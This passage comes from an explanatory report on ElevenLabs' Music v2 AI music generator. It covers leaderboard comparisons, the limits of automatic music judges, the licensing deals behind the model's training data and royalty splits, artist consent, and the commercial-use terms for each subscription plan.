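| Rival | Lead over Music v1 on the older vocal leaderboard | Lead over Music v1 in November 2026 |
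|---|---|---|
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 72 points | −9 points |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 69 points | −1 point |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 60 points | 49 points |

Music v1 initially scored clearly below both MiniMax models but later scored about the same as them. The changes, of about 70 and 80 points, are far larger than the margins of error. New voters, different prompts or changes to the models could each have contributed, but the scores alone don't show which did.

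Music v2's lead over Music v1 differs by 45 points between the instrumental and vocal leaderboards. A change of test alone can evidently produce a difference that large, even if v2 improved equally on instrumental and vocal music. A fair comparison would have the same evaluators judge both models on both kinds of music in the same period.

Scores from different leaderboards can't be compared directly, because each leaderboard sets its scale using a different reference model. Music v2's 1050 points for instrumentals and 1002 for songs therefore don't show that it is better at instrumentals. Music v1's fall from 1022 on the older vocal leaderboard to 999 in November doesn't show that it got worse either, because the older leaderboard used a different reference model, FUZZ-1.1 Pro, fixed at 1000.

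### What the votes leave out

Evaluators hear one take from a short prompt, whereas a songwriter using Music v2 might write a composition plan, regenerate the bridge twice and choose the best chorus from several attempts. The test can't measure how well a regenerated bridge fits or whether the rest of the song stays the same, so its results are little help in judging the editing tools that ElevenLabs promoted most heavily.

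It also doesn't separately measure how well the model sings lyrics written by someone else. Each model writes its own lyrics, so good or bad lyrics could sway listeners' votes regardless of the singing. Users who supply their own lyrics may get quite different results.

Artificial Analysis tests other promised abilities little or not at all. It gives each prompt a single genre, so it is a poor test of whether a model can move from opera to metal within a song. Hip-hop and rap share one genre, but its score wouldn't separate fast, dense verses from slow ones. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* describes the vocal leaderboard as a ranking of English-language systems, so a songwriter working in Japanese or Spanish can't rely on it.

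Long-range structure may affect votes less than the three-minute tracks suggest, because an evaluator can vote after ten seconds, which is about 6% of such a track and may come before the first chorus. Evaluators can listen for longer, but there is some evidence from another platform that people lose patience. Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) reported in *Music Arena*, a conference presentation, that the median listening time for the first track was three times that for the second.

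### Academic tests and automatic scores

That platform is separate from the Artificial Analysis site, which is also called Music Arena. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built it to let people type their own prompts and compare the results. After listening to at least four seconds of each of two tracks, users can choose one, call it a tie or reject both as bad. In *Music Arena*, Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) promised monthly releases of the votes and, where licences allow, the audio, which would let other researchers check the rankings. At launch, the platform supported models from Google, Stability AI and Riffusion, among others, but none from ElevenLabs.

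Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers also train software to predict how people would rate songs. For *SongBench*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked music experts to rate 11,717 songs from 1 to 10 on vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and overall musicality. They then trained a model to predict these ratings. On songs from generators outside its training data, the model's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.78 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

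SongBench is much better at detecting large differences than small ones. When one song came from Suno and the other from the weaker open model LeVo, it picked the experts' favourite 86% of the time. With two songs from the same generator, it did so only 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It probably couldn't reliably distinguish Music v1 from Music v2, because their vocal scores are close. Wu and colleagues included no ElevenLabs models in their comparison.

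*YuE2* uses SongBench as one of several measures in WildSongBench, a set of 192 real user requests in English and Chinese. The other measures cover production quality, how closely a song follows the prompt and how accurately the lyrics are sung. WildSongBench is useful for comparing Suno, Mureka and the open models, but the results in *YuE2* again include nothing from ElevenLabs.

*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out ElevenLabs. The researchers generated 26,000 half-minute tracks with 13 systems and measured how well the instrumental parts matched the prompt and a reference recording's genre, tempo and tone colour. These measurements can show that a model ignored a request for slow jazz, but not whether anyone would enjoy the result. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to check their combined score against human judgments.

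Running one of these automatic judges on Music v2 would be cheap, but the result might mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a judge on about 17,500 human comparisons. It uses the same idea as Bradley-Terry:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Here s is the judge's score for a single track. On new pairs, the judge chose the same track as people 71% of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 97% when it predicted a large difference between the two tracks, but was no better than chance when it predicted a very small one.

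An automatic judge can also rate everything from an unfamiliar generator too high or too low, perhaps because of the generator's typical mixing or instrument sounds. TuneJury corrects for this with a set of human votes on each new model. An automatic score for Music v2 would therefore need some listening tests before anyone could trust it.

### When developers test their own models

Many of ElevenLabs' rivals publish test results for their own models. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* describes blind comparisons that Alibaba ran with professional raters. These results can be checked unusually directly, because Alibaba's model was also on the older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, under the name JazzCat. The last column below applies the win-rate formula to the leaderboard scores.

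| Opponent | Qwen-Music's win rate in Alibaba's test | Win rate implied by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 66.7% | 54% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 59.1% | 53% |
| Mureka V8 | 58.3% | 47% |
| Suno V5 | 55.4% | 53% |
| Suno V5.5 | 50.3% | 42% |

Qwen-Music did better against all five opponents in its developer's test than with public raters, and two of its apparent wins became losses in the public results. The gap could arise without dishonesty, because professional raters may have different tastes from the public and the developer chooses the prompts and settings. Feng and colleagues note a similar difference for StepAudio 3 Music, whose internal test supplied the lyrics, while Artificial Analysis had each model write its own.

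Automatic scores are easier to inflate, because a developer can use the same judge to improve a model and then to grade it. HeartMuLa's developers used SongEval, an older automatic judge, to train their model. In the *YuE2* tests, HeartMuLa had the highest SongEval average of any system, 4.55 out of 5, but its SongBench score of 6.25 was lower than that of every version of Suno. StepFun used SongBench to select training songs for StepAudio 3 Music before reporting the model's SongBench results, although Mureka V9 still beat it on all seven qualities.

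When the TuneJury researchers adjusted a small Stability AI model's output to raise their judge's scores, the scores rose, but the music matched its prompts less well and moved further from a reference collection of real music.

A developer can get a similar boost without any training. For one version of its results, the YuE2 team generated eight songs per prompt and kept the one with the highest SongBench musicality score. This version had the highest SongBench average of all the systems tested, 6.96, compared with 6.56 for Suno v6, which had only two attempts per prompt. But the experts the team asked to listen preferred Suno v6 in 59.3% of judgments and YuE2 in 31.6%. The team treats such expert judgments as its main evidence of quality.

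## The music it was trained on and how rights holders are paid

ElevenLabs described Music v2 on its product page as "Trained on licensed data only", and the line was still there at the end of August 2026. The launch announcement seems to have made the same claim at first. Chowdhry's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching* quotes a sentence from it that included the words "trained only on licensed data" and a promise of "no restrictions" on how customers use their tracks. The current text contains neither phrase and describes the model as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers".

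ElevenLabs hasn't explained the change. The company kept the claim on the product page, so the change probably isn't a retraction. ElevenLabs may have rewritten the sentence because the promise of "no restrictions" was wrong, as its terms limit what customers may do.

### What the claim leaves out

The newer wording is weaker because a company can work with labels and publishers on a model and still train it partly on unlicensed music, which "licensed data only" rules out. Readers can't tell from either wording which catalogues ElevenLabs used, how many songs they contained or whether anyone outside the company checked.

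"Licensed" may also cover more than music from labels and publishers. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists its users' content alongside "certain other licensed content", which implies that Suno counts that content as licensed. ElevenLabs' company-wide terms, as recorded by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, let users opt out of "our use of your Content for training", so some training on customers' content appears to be the default. The word "licensed" therefore doesn't rule out that Music v2 was trained on customers' songs, though the terms don't show that it was.

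A California law should make this easier to check. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish information about their training data on their websites, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) lists the required details, which include the types and counts of data, its licensing status and when the developer collected it. Suno has published a disclosure, but ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published one for Music v2.

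What is public comes mostly from announcements of individual deals. The main ones cover different rights and different products:

| Announced | Partner | Right covered | Who chooses to take part | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | SourceAudio | Recordings and compositions | Rights holders, deal by deal | AI training; no model named |
| August 2025 | Merlin | Recordings | Member labels and distributors | Eleven Music Pro |
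| August 2025 | Kobalt | Compositions | Songwriters | Eleven Music Pro |
| April 2026 | Believe | Recordings, at least for its TuneCore artists | TuneCore artists who join a programme | AI training; no model named |
| September 2026 | Universal | Not specified | Artists and songwriters | A separate platform for fans |

### SourceAudio and production music

SourceAudio is a marketplace where broadcasters, advertisers and film-makers license music. Its network of more than 4,000 catalogues includes production music, which composers write for programmes and advertisements. On 22 July 2025, two weeks before Music v1 came out, SourceAudio (2025) announced that it would be ElevenLabs' preferred music licensing partner. By then, rights holders had opted 14 million of the platform's 33 million songs into its AI licensing programme.

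Those 14 million songs are cleared for both the recording and the composition, as SourceAudio explained when it launched the programme that June. Licensees therefore do not have to license a recording from a label and then find the songwriter. Rights holders see each deal's price, structure and intended use before deciding whether to join. ElevenLabs may therefore have licensed far fewer than the 14 million songs on offer, and Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* reasonably called it unclear whether the company could use every track.

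SourceAudio also sells extra data with the songs, such as an analysis of each song's sections and separate tracks for individual instruments. StepFun had to produce similar information with software. It isn't known whether ElevenLabs bought any of SourceAudio's extra data.

SourceAudio pays rights holders either up front or over the term of a licence. Its deals with AI companies in May 2025, before it announced its ElevenLabs deal, added $1.35 million in annual revenue for participating artists and publishers. Those deals covered only some of the 14 million songs; divided among all of them, the revenue would be just under ten cents per song per year. SourceAudio reported that some catalogues were earning more than $100,000 a year.

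ElevenLabs had other suppliers. Billboard reported a deal with the music distributor LANDR, and ElevenLabs' chief executive, Staniszewski, mentioned "a number of other partners" that the company hadn't named in its press release. LANDR's opt-in programme for independent artists now gives them 25% of its net licensing revenue, up from 20%, according to Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme*. LANDR divides the money by each artist's contribution to the dataset and announced its first payouts in 2026.

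### Merlin, Kobalt and Eleven Music Pro

ElevenLabs announced its agreements with Merlin and Kobalt on the day it launched Music v1, which led some writers to assume that the model was trained on their music. AI Musicpreneur, for example, reported that ElevenLabs trained the model on licensed data from Kobalt and Merlin before the launch.

The company's press release doesn't support this. ElevenLabs credited "a range of partners" with helping to develop the first model and tied the Merlin and Kobalt deals to Eleven Music Pro. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* describes the basic tier as trained on production music, with cleared songs from Kobalt and Merlin reserved for Pro. Billboard's source expected Pro to appear within weeks or months.

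ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have released a model under that name. Its next major music model was Music v2, almost ten months later. Music v2 could be Pro under a new name, or it could have been trained on some of the Kobalt and Merlin songs without being the model originally planned. ElevenLabs could also have postponed or dropped its plan to use those songs.

ElevenLabs describes Music v2 as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers," the same phrase it used for Music v1 in August 2025. The phrase may refer to Merlin, which represents labels, and Kobalt, a publisher. But if Music v1 was trained on production music, the phrase doesn't show that Music v2 was trained on anything else.

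Staniszewski added to the confusion in a launch-day interview when he named Merlin, Kobalt and SourceAudio among the partners helping "to bring the current product to the market", Billboard reported. The press release clearly assigns Merlin's and Kobalt's artists and songwriters to the later model, so he may have meant that those two companies advised on safeguards or lent their support.

When ElevenLabs launched ElevenMusic in April 2026, four weeks before Music v2 came out, its music strategy lead, Derek Cournoyer, referred to "our fully licensed music model". Music Business Worldwide's report on the launch mentioned the Merlin and Kobalt partnerships, but a model trained entirely on SourceAudio's catalogue could also be fully licensed. No public evidence shows whether Music v2 was trained on any Kobalt or Merlin songs.

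Kobalt told its songwriters that their share of the money would depend on how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training. Songwriters who receive a royalty statement from this pool may therefore take it as a sign that a model used Kobalt's songs.

### Believe and the artists on TuneCore

Believe is a music company that owns TuneCore, a service that artists use to release their own recordings. It confirmed its licensing agreement with ElevenLabs on 30 April 2026, 26 days before the release of Music v2.

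The Decoder reported that ElevenLabs had licensed the training data for Music v2 partly through Believe. ElevenLabs' announcement mentions "recent licensing collaborations with Believe" as part of a wider move towards licensed AI music, but does not say that Believe's recordings were used to train the model. Twenty-six days would be a short time to collect, label and train on recordings, but Believe could have signed the agreement and delivered the music before announcing it.

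According to TuneCore (2026), artists who agree to the deal allow ElevenLabs to train its models on their recordings, and ElevenLabs compensates the "participating catalogues". For now, the deal involves no consumer product that credits or features a particular artist. TuneCore doesn't state how much artists earn.

Its description of the ElevenLabs deal also covers only recordings, not compositions. Many self-releasing artists write their own songs and could license both, but those who record other people's songs could not license the compositions.

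Artists take part by joining TuneCore's AI & Data Protection Program. TuneCore explains in its help pages that joining covers training deals in general. Artists get 20 days to review a new deal only if the AI company might generate something associated with them, such as a remix or an imitation of their voice. Joining doesn't guarantee that ElevenLabs will choose their music.

The programme also includes protection against unauthorised AI use. TuneCore shows a separate switch for Udio, so artists can leave that deal and stay in the programme, but it doesn't show one for ElevenLabs. An artist who wants the protection but not the ElevenLabs deal may therefore have to leave the programme and lose the protection.

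### Universal's separate platform

ElevenLabs' agreement with Universal covers a separate remix platform, so it is not evidence of what Music v2 or v2.5 was trained on. ElevenLabs says the platform will also offer "personalized vocal experiences". The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* describes the platform as limited to tracks from artists who choose to take part.

The announcement doesn't specify whether ElevenLabs may train a general music model on Universal's catalogue, or how the licence distinguishes recordings from compositions. Remixing an existing song involves rights in both the recording and the composition, so the platform will presumably need permission for each.

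### How Kobalt's songwriters get paid

Kobalt's terms are the best known, mainly because journalists obtained an email and a note that the publisher sent to its clients. The agreement applies worldwide for two years, so it will end in August 2027 if it began when ElevenLabs announced it. Neither account explains whether ElevenLabs may keep selling a model trained on Kobalt's songs after that.

A song qualifies only if Kobalt controls all of its mechanical rights, which are the rights to copy and distribute the composition, and Merlin has cleared the recording. For example, a song written by a Kobalt songwriter alone and released by an independent label in Merlin qualifies if both sides opt in. It wouldn't qualify if she had written it with someone who has another publisher, even if she wrote most of it, or if Universal owned the recording.

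These conditions probably exclude many hits, because a hit's writers often have different publishers. Kobalt claims to represent, on average, more than 35% of the top 100 songs and albums in the US and UK, but that figure is therefore a poor guide to how many hits ElevenLabs could use. Kobalt did plan to accept songs whose recordings come from ElevenLabs' other licensed partners, so the Believe deal could add some songs if Kobalt controls the whole composition.

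Music Business Worldwide describes an approximately equal division of royalties between compositions and recordings. In streaming, the composition side typically gets about 25% and the recording side about 75%. Here is how each split would divide a hypothetical royalty pool of $100:

| Split | Compositions | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ElevenLabs terms | $50 | $50 |
| Typical streaming terms | $25 | $75 |

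From the same $100, the composition side would get twice as much as it does from streaming, and the recording side would get a third less. Publishers and labels would then take their cuts from these amounts. The split also doesn't show how much ElevenLabs pays into the pool, so half of it could still be very little.

Kobalt's songwriters then share their part of the money in proportion to how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training. Billboard's source added that the shares also depend on each song's popularity, measured by "digital proxies" from other online platforms. The exact formula isn't public, but a simple version would be:

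payment = pool × (n × w) / (sum of n × w for all participants)

- n is the number of a songwriter's works in the training data.
- w is the average popularity weight of those works.

Suppose only two songwriters share the $50 for compositions. Ana has 30 songs in the data and Ben has 10. If every song counts equally, Ana gets $37.50 and Ben gets $12.50. If Ben's songs are far more popular and each has a weight of 6, while each of Ana's has a weight of 1, her total is 30 and his is 60, so Ana gets $16.67 and Ben gets $33.33. The choice of weights can reverse the result, but Billboard's source declined to specify the proxies.

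As described, payments don't depend on which songs influenced a particular output. This makes the scheme practical, because it is very hard to trace a generated chorus back to individual training songs. It also means a songwriter whose work influences the model unusually strongly gets nothing extra.

The agreement also has a "most favoured nation" clause. If ElevenLabs gives any owner of recordings better terms, Kobalt's terms automatically improve to match. Suppose ElevenLabs pays $50 each for recordings and compositions, and a large label then negotiates $60 for equivalent use of its recordings. ElevenLabs would also have to pay $60 for the compositions, so its total payment would rise by $20.

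Music Business Worldwide suggested at the time that this might put off large labels that want a bigger share than publishers. Universal signed a deal 13 months later, but it was for a separate platform and its terms are undisclosed, so it doesn't show that Universal accepted equal shares or that the clause took effect.

Less is known about Merlin's agreement. Billboard's source described its payments and safeguards as similar to Kobalt's.

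### The case for licensing

Supporters mainly argue that these deals let rights holders choose whether to take part and pay them, instead of allowing their music to be copied without permission. A Kobalt representative told TechCrunch that songwriters have to opt in, and said the benefits included a new source of income, a share in its growth and protection against misuse. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing* (2025) repeats those comments. Jeremy Sirota, Merlin's chief executive at the time, also pointed to "consents, compensation, and guardrails".

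Publishers have another reason to like the deal. Section 115 of US copyright law limits their freedom to negotiate streaming rates, but they can bargain freely over AI training. A publishing source told Music Business Worldwide that equal shares were fair because publishers bring the lyrics and composition while labels bring the recording. David Israelite, head of the US publishers' trade association, made a similar argument in April 2025, before ElevenLabs announced its deals.

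Believe's founder, Denis Ladegaillerie, extends the argument to musicians who use AI themselves. In Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, he argues that AI platforms with downloadable music can create value for artists if they have proper licences and pay fairly for training. He considers licensing and fair payment more important than whether a platform keeps its output inside its own app.

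These supporters all represent organisations that earn money from licensing music, so their approval isn't independent evidence that artists do well. But they have a strong point that when a company copies a songwriter's music without a licence, the songwriter gets no agreed payment and no control over how the company uses it.

The promised protection is harder to assess. Kobalt's email listed safeguards including a ban on "identifiable soundalikes" and the use of watermarks and fingerprinting to monitor what users do with the output. Its client note also described an outside company that would detect and block copyrighted material. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026) still bans prompts that name artists or songs, but it doesn't guarantee that any output carries a watermark, and it makes customers responsible for checking clearance. ElevenLabs may still watermark most tracks, but customers and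 rights holders can't rely on those public terms to ensure it.

### Whose consent counts

On 22 June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter about AI deals. In *Artists Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals Without Meaningful Consent* (European Music Managers Alliance, 2026), they call for "No default opt-ins" and "No forced AI clauses". They also want creators to know which rights a deal includes, which uses it permits, how long it lasts and how to withdraw.

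Their complaint is mainly about labels and publishers. MMF Aotearoa, a New Zealand music managers' group that signed the letter, calls it "hypocrisy" for these companies to demand that AI developers ask permission while denying artists and songwriters the same right. According to AXS TV, lawyers for leading artists had learned that common wording in existing US contracts might allow labels and publishers to include artists' works in AI training.

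IFPI, the trade body for record companies, replied that its members were fighting unauthorised use and building licensing models that pay artists and songwriters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. The reply leaves open who decides whether a particular song is used for training.

The objection applies differently to each of ElevenLabs' partners. Kobalt says its songwriters choose for themselves. Merlin's members, which are labels and distributors, decide whether to opt in, so a singer's say depends on her contract with her label. She also can't check a public list for her label, because Merlin shares its full membership list only under confidentiality agreements, according to its *Policy on AI*. TuneCore's artists join directly, but the programme combines training with protection. *Artists and songwriters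 warn AI deals*, from The Executive Brief, also mentions Billboard reporting on AI clauses in some of Believe's contracts.

Consent can also become outdated when a product changes. Kobalt's 2025 email described a production music library for studios, brands and creators. By April 2026, ElevenLabs was promoting ElevenMusic to fans who wanted to remix songs, and Billboard found it unclear whether this would affect how songwriters were paid. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026) makes the general point that permission for one product doesn't necessarily extend to training a model or generating new performances. Whether Kobalt's songwriters need to agree again depends on contract wording that isn't public.

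Withdrawing may also have a limited effect. If an artist leaves TuneCore's programme, TuneCore tells the AI company to "stop future participation" of that artist's music, but doesn't promise that the company will retrain a model already trained on it.

Even artists who are happy to take part may struggle to check their payments. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* asks when artists will be paid, how they could audit the payments and whether a label could use the money to recover an earlier advance. The same questions apply to ElevenLabs' deals. A songwriter can't tell whether a payment is correct without knowing the size of the pool, the number of songs in it and the popularity weights.

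### Competition with the people who supplied the music

A songwriter can agree to a deal, be paid correctly and still lose work to the resulting model. Kerr, in *ElevenLabs and the new logic of licensed AI music*, argues that licensing could speed up this loss of work, because businesses that avoided AI music for legal reasons can now buy it with fewer worries.

She expects production music to be affected first, since its buyers often care more about price and speed than about who wrote it. ElevenLabs markets Music v2 to the same buyers with the words "No sync fees. No clearance delays." Customers pay sync fees to use music in a film, programme or advertisement, and these fees are a major source of income for production composers. If ElevenLabs trained Music v1 on production music, as Music Business Worldwide reported, it used some of these composers' work to build a product that competes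 with them.

Kobalt told its songwriters that the service wasn't "meant to replace traditional uses" of their music. But its suggested uses included background music for brands, agencies and studios, which composers already write. An AI track could sometimes be used where the client would otherwise have had no music, but nobody has published figures that separate these cases from lost commissions.

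Kerr is also concerned about session musicians, who often play for a one-off fee and don't own copyright in the recording. A label can license the recording for training without paying the musicians any of the new income. Equal shares for compositions and recordings don't help them, because both shares go to rights holders.

Kerr cites a projection from CISAC, an international confederation of songwriters' and composers' societies, that generative AI could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. A policy brief from Duke University (2025) gives the same percentage and puts the annual loss at €4 billion. Both figures cover generative AI in general, so they don't show how much of the loss would come from licensed models like Music v2 or how much training royalties could replace.

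## What "cleared for commercial use" permits

ElevenLabs describes Music v2 as "cleared for commercial use", meaning that the company itself permits customers to use their songs, within limits that depend on their plan. Its Music Terms, last revised on 9 October 2026, give the details. They apply to all its music models, so tracks from Music v2 and Music v2.5 come with the same rights unless ElevenLabs publishes extra terms for one of them.

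### Rights by plan

| Plan | Who may subscribe | Release on music streaming services | Commercial use in media | Credit to ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | No | Most uses, but no downloads | Required |
| Starter | Individuals | No | Most uses | Not required |
| Creator and Pro | Individuals | Yes | Most uses | Not required |
| Scale | Individuals, and organisations with fewer than 10 employees | Yes | Most uses | Not required |
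| Business | Individuals, and organisations with fewer than 50 employees | Yes | Most uses | Not required |
| Enterprise Music Lite | Anyone | Yes | Most uses | Not required |
| Enterprise Music | Anyone | Yes | All uses | Not required |

"Most uses" covers all online and offline uses except film, television, radio and Studio Games. "Studio Games" is ElevenLabs' term for games that make money and are too big to count as indie games.

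ElevenLabs' terms conflict on what Free plan users may do with their music. The *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), the general contract for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, limits Free users to non-commercial purposes. But it also gives the music terms priority where the two conflict, so the music terms' wider permission probably applies. That permission is of little practical use, because Free users can't download their tracks.

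A company with two employees needs the Scale plan even if it makes only one jingle a year, because the cheaper plans are for individuals. ElevenLabs can suspend an account on the wrong plan, and the customer may lose their tracks.

Musicians need at least the Creator plan to release music on streaming services, but high-quality downloads (lossless files or MP3s at 192 kilobits per second) require Pro or higher.

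An upgrade also covers songs already in the account, so someone who made a song on Starter can move to Creator and release it. Their rights after a downgrade are less clear, because each song then falls under the plan "in effect when that Output was created", which for this song was Starter. The company's 2025 terms avoided this problem by treating older songs as if the customer had made them on the higher plan, but the current terms lack that wording. Anyone who plans to downgrade would be safer generating a new version of the song on Creator and releasing that version.

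### Music libraries and resale

Customers need written permission to put their tracks in a music library. ElevenLabs defines a library as any collection that other people may use, license, download or add to their own content, whether or not they pay. A free pack of ten background tracks for other video makers would therefore count. Storing tracks for a company's own use is fine.

ElevenLabs runs its own library, the Music Marketplace, which opened inside ElevenCreative in March 2026. Customers can publish tracks there for others to license. According to AI Musicpreneur, buyers choose between licences for social media, paid marketing and offline use, and sellers receive dollars or ElevenLabs credits.

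Reselling the model also needs permission, and ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026) bar customers from passing on access to the music API. A meditation app that generates its own soundtracks and plays them to users isn't reselling the model. Letting users enter their own prompts could count as making the model available to them, so the developer of an app that does this should ask ElevenLabs first. Authorised resellers, and companies whose main product is AI music, must display the ElevenLabs name prominently.

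### A video maker, an agency and a game studio

A video maker who works alone and subscribes to the Starter plan can use their tracks in YouTube videos, including sponsored ones, and in online advertisements without crediting ElevenLabs. They can generate 17 minutes of music a month, or about five three-minute songs, including any takes they discard. They have to upgrade before releasing a track on Spotify.

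Maya's work could still run into the exceptions, because the Music Terms don't define film, television or radio. A ten-minute drama on YouTube could count as an online video or a film. ElevenLabs' first music terms, from August 2025, ruled out only "offline" films and programmes for paid self-serve plans. The current exception isn't limited to offline use. It is also unclear whether a large company may publish a video that Maya makes for it with music from her individual plan.

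A 60-person agency making a television advertisement needs the full Enterprise Music plan, because it is too big for Scale and Business, and Enterprise Music Lite excludes television. Hiring a freelancer on Pro to generate the track wouldn't help, as the exception applies to her tracks too. The agency could use Lite for drafts and an online version of the advertisement, then upgrade before the broadcast. The upgrade would cover the tracks the agency had already made.

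The third customer is a four-person studio on Scale that sells a game with a generated soundtrack. To count as an indie game, it must pass two tests:

- The game has earned less than $500,000 since its release, including all versions and downloadable extras.
- The company earned less than $1 million from all its games in its last completed financial year, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

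Both figures exclude store fees and refunds. If the game costs $20 and the store keeps 30%, the studio earns $14 a copy, and the 35,715th sale takes the game past $500,000. The studio then has 60 days to get a plan that covers Studio Games.

After that, the studio must stop using the music in the game, though copies it has already distributed can keep it. The terms don't address whether a later update to one of those copies counts as a new copy. For a game that is updated every month, that could determine whether the studio has to replace the music.

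The second test can disqualify a game sooner, even before its first sale, if the studio's previous game earned $1.2 million last year. The rule is harder to apply when a small developer works with a large publisher, because it refers to a game "developed or published by" a company below the limit. Read literally, a small developer would be enough, but ElevenLabs may have meant that both companies must be below the limit.

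### How the terms changed around the launch

ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), dated 25 November, are the last known terms from before the May launch. They gave customers on paid self-serve plans, from Starter to Business, much narrower rights than those customers have now.

| Use | Paid self-serve plans that allowed it in November 2025 | Paid self-serve plans that allow it in October 2026 |
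|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | Scale and Business | All |
| Podcasts without a sponsor | Pro, Scale and Business | All |
| Indie games | Pro, Scale and Business | All |
| CDs, vinyl and other physical media | None | All |
| Film and television | None | None |
| Release on streaming services | Creator and above | Creator and above |
| Any permitted use without a credit | None | All |

Under the November terms, Maya couldn't have made a sponsored video, and no self-serve plan covered work for corporate clients.

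Those terms may never have applied to Music v2, because ElevenLabs wrote them for v1 and its minor updates. At launch, The Decoder reported only that commercial clearance began with the Starter plan. By 7 August 2026, *ElevenLabs Music* (2026), a page by invideo, a video company that offers the model, listed film, television and Studio Games as the exceptions for self-serve customers. Those customers therefore seem to have gained the broader rights by August, possibly when Music v2 launched.

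The November terms were already stricter than the first music terms, in which ElevenLabs (2025) allowed most online commercial use on every paid plan. The first terms didn't bar Starter customers from releasing songs on streaming services, but they did bar Enterprise customers from doing so. They also allowed small music libraries, which now need permission.

Customers have good reason to keep a dated copy of the terms with each project, because ElevenLabs can revise the terms again. A change that materially reduces customers' rights normally takes effect only 30 days after ElevenLabs notifies them.

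### Separate rules for ElevenMusic

ElevenMusic has its own subscription and terms of use, so the table of plans above doesn't cover it. Both ElevenMusic and the main ElevenLabs service sell a plan called Pro, but White explains that paying for one doesn't add credits to the other. A songwriter with ElevenMusic Pro therefore can't assume she has the rights the table lists for Pro.

In June 2026, ElevenLabs was still discouraging commercial users from using ElevenMusic. It relaxed this position with the September rules that Mulliner announced, which let users keep the rights in their songs even if they cancel or downgrade. Free users of ElevenMusic can download five lossless files a day, and Pro users can download 400 a month. Free users of the main service can't download anything.

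Commercial use still varies by plan, so "rights" on the Free plan may not include the right to sell a song. The announcement leaves the details to ElevenMusic's terms.

The block on downloading tracks that reference other artists' songs presumably covers remixes of music that other people have shared in the app, so a user can make such a remix but can't download it for an advertisement. For commercial work, ElevenCreative remains the simpler choice. White describes its music as licensed for "nearly all commercial use cases", which is more accurate than the launch announcement's "every track you generate is yours to use".

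### Who has to check a track

ElevenLabs promised ElevenCreative customers "No clearance delays", but its Music Terms make customers "responsible for reviewing Output for clearance before using, publishing, or distributing it".

"Clearance" means different things in the two statements. For a well-known song, it means finding the owners of the recording and the composition and agreeing a price with each. A newly generated track has no such owners, so the customer saves that time. But somebody still has to check whether the track is too close to an existing song, and ElevenLabs gives that job to the customer.

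Customers also promise that their use of a track won't violate anyone's rights. Another clause forbids using music only if they know, or should reasonably know, that it is infringing. The promise has no such limit, so a customer could break it even after listening carefully and recognising nothing.

The right amount of checking depends on the use. For background music in a staff training video, it may be enough to listen for familiar tunes and search for distinctive lyrics. Before a national campaign, an agency might pay a musicologist to compare the melody with existing songs. The agency should also keep the prompt, the composition plan and the original file, which would help show how it made the track.

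### If someone makes a claim

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, often including the cost of legal defence. Software companies often give one to customers in case a third party claims that the software infringes its rights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that many generative AI providers hesitate to offer the same protection, especially for their systems' output.

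Some AI companies do offer customers copyright protection. Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, a law firm's note on a December 2023 change, said such protection had "become standard over the past year" for certain customers and advised customers to read the exclusions.

Under ElevenLabs' general terms, the customer must indemnify the company, covering its losses and legal costs from claims about the customer's content or use of the service. ElevenLabs makes no matching promise to the customer in these terms. It disclaims any warranty that the service doesn't infringe other people's rights, and it caps its total liability at $100 or what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

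Suppose the game studio has paid ElevenLabs $1,000 over the past year when a songwriter claims that the game's title music copies her melody. The studio settles for $40,000. Even if it had a valid claim against ElevenLabs, it could recover no more than $1,000 under the cap. If the songwriter also sued ElevenLabs, the studio might have to pay ElevenLabs' legal costs too. Local law may limit some of these clauses, and customers in Europe have different general terms.

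Enterprise customers can negotiate their own contracts, and those may include an indemnity. ElevenLabs doesn't promise one in its Music Terms, even on the full Enterprise Music plan. The 60-person agency should therefore ask for it in writing and check four things:

- whether it covers the music itself or only the software
- whether it still applies after the agency edits a track or adds its own lyrics
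- whether a forbidden word in a prompt would cancel it
- how much ElevenLabs would pay

### What the filters catch and miss

ElevenLabs tries to prevent some of these claims by banning artists' names, song titles and recognisable lyrics from prompts, as it did for Music v1. Taken literally, these rules would ban many ordinary words, since "Hello" and "Home" are song titles and Prince, Heart and Europe are artists. ElevenLabs presumably considers the user's intent, but it doesn't explain in its terms how it distinguishes an ordinary word from a reference to a musician.

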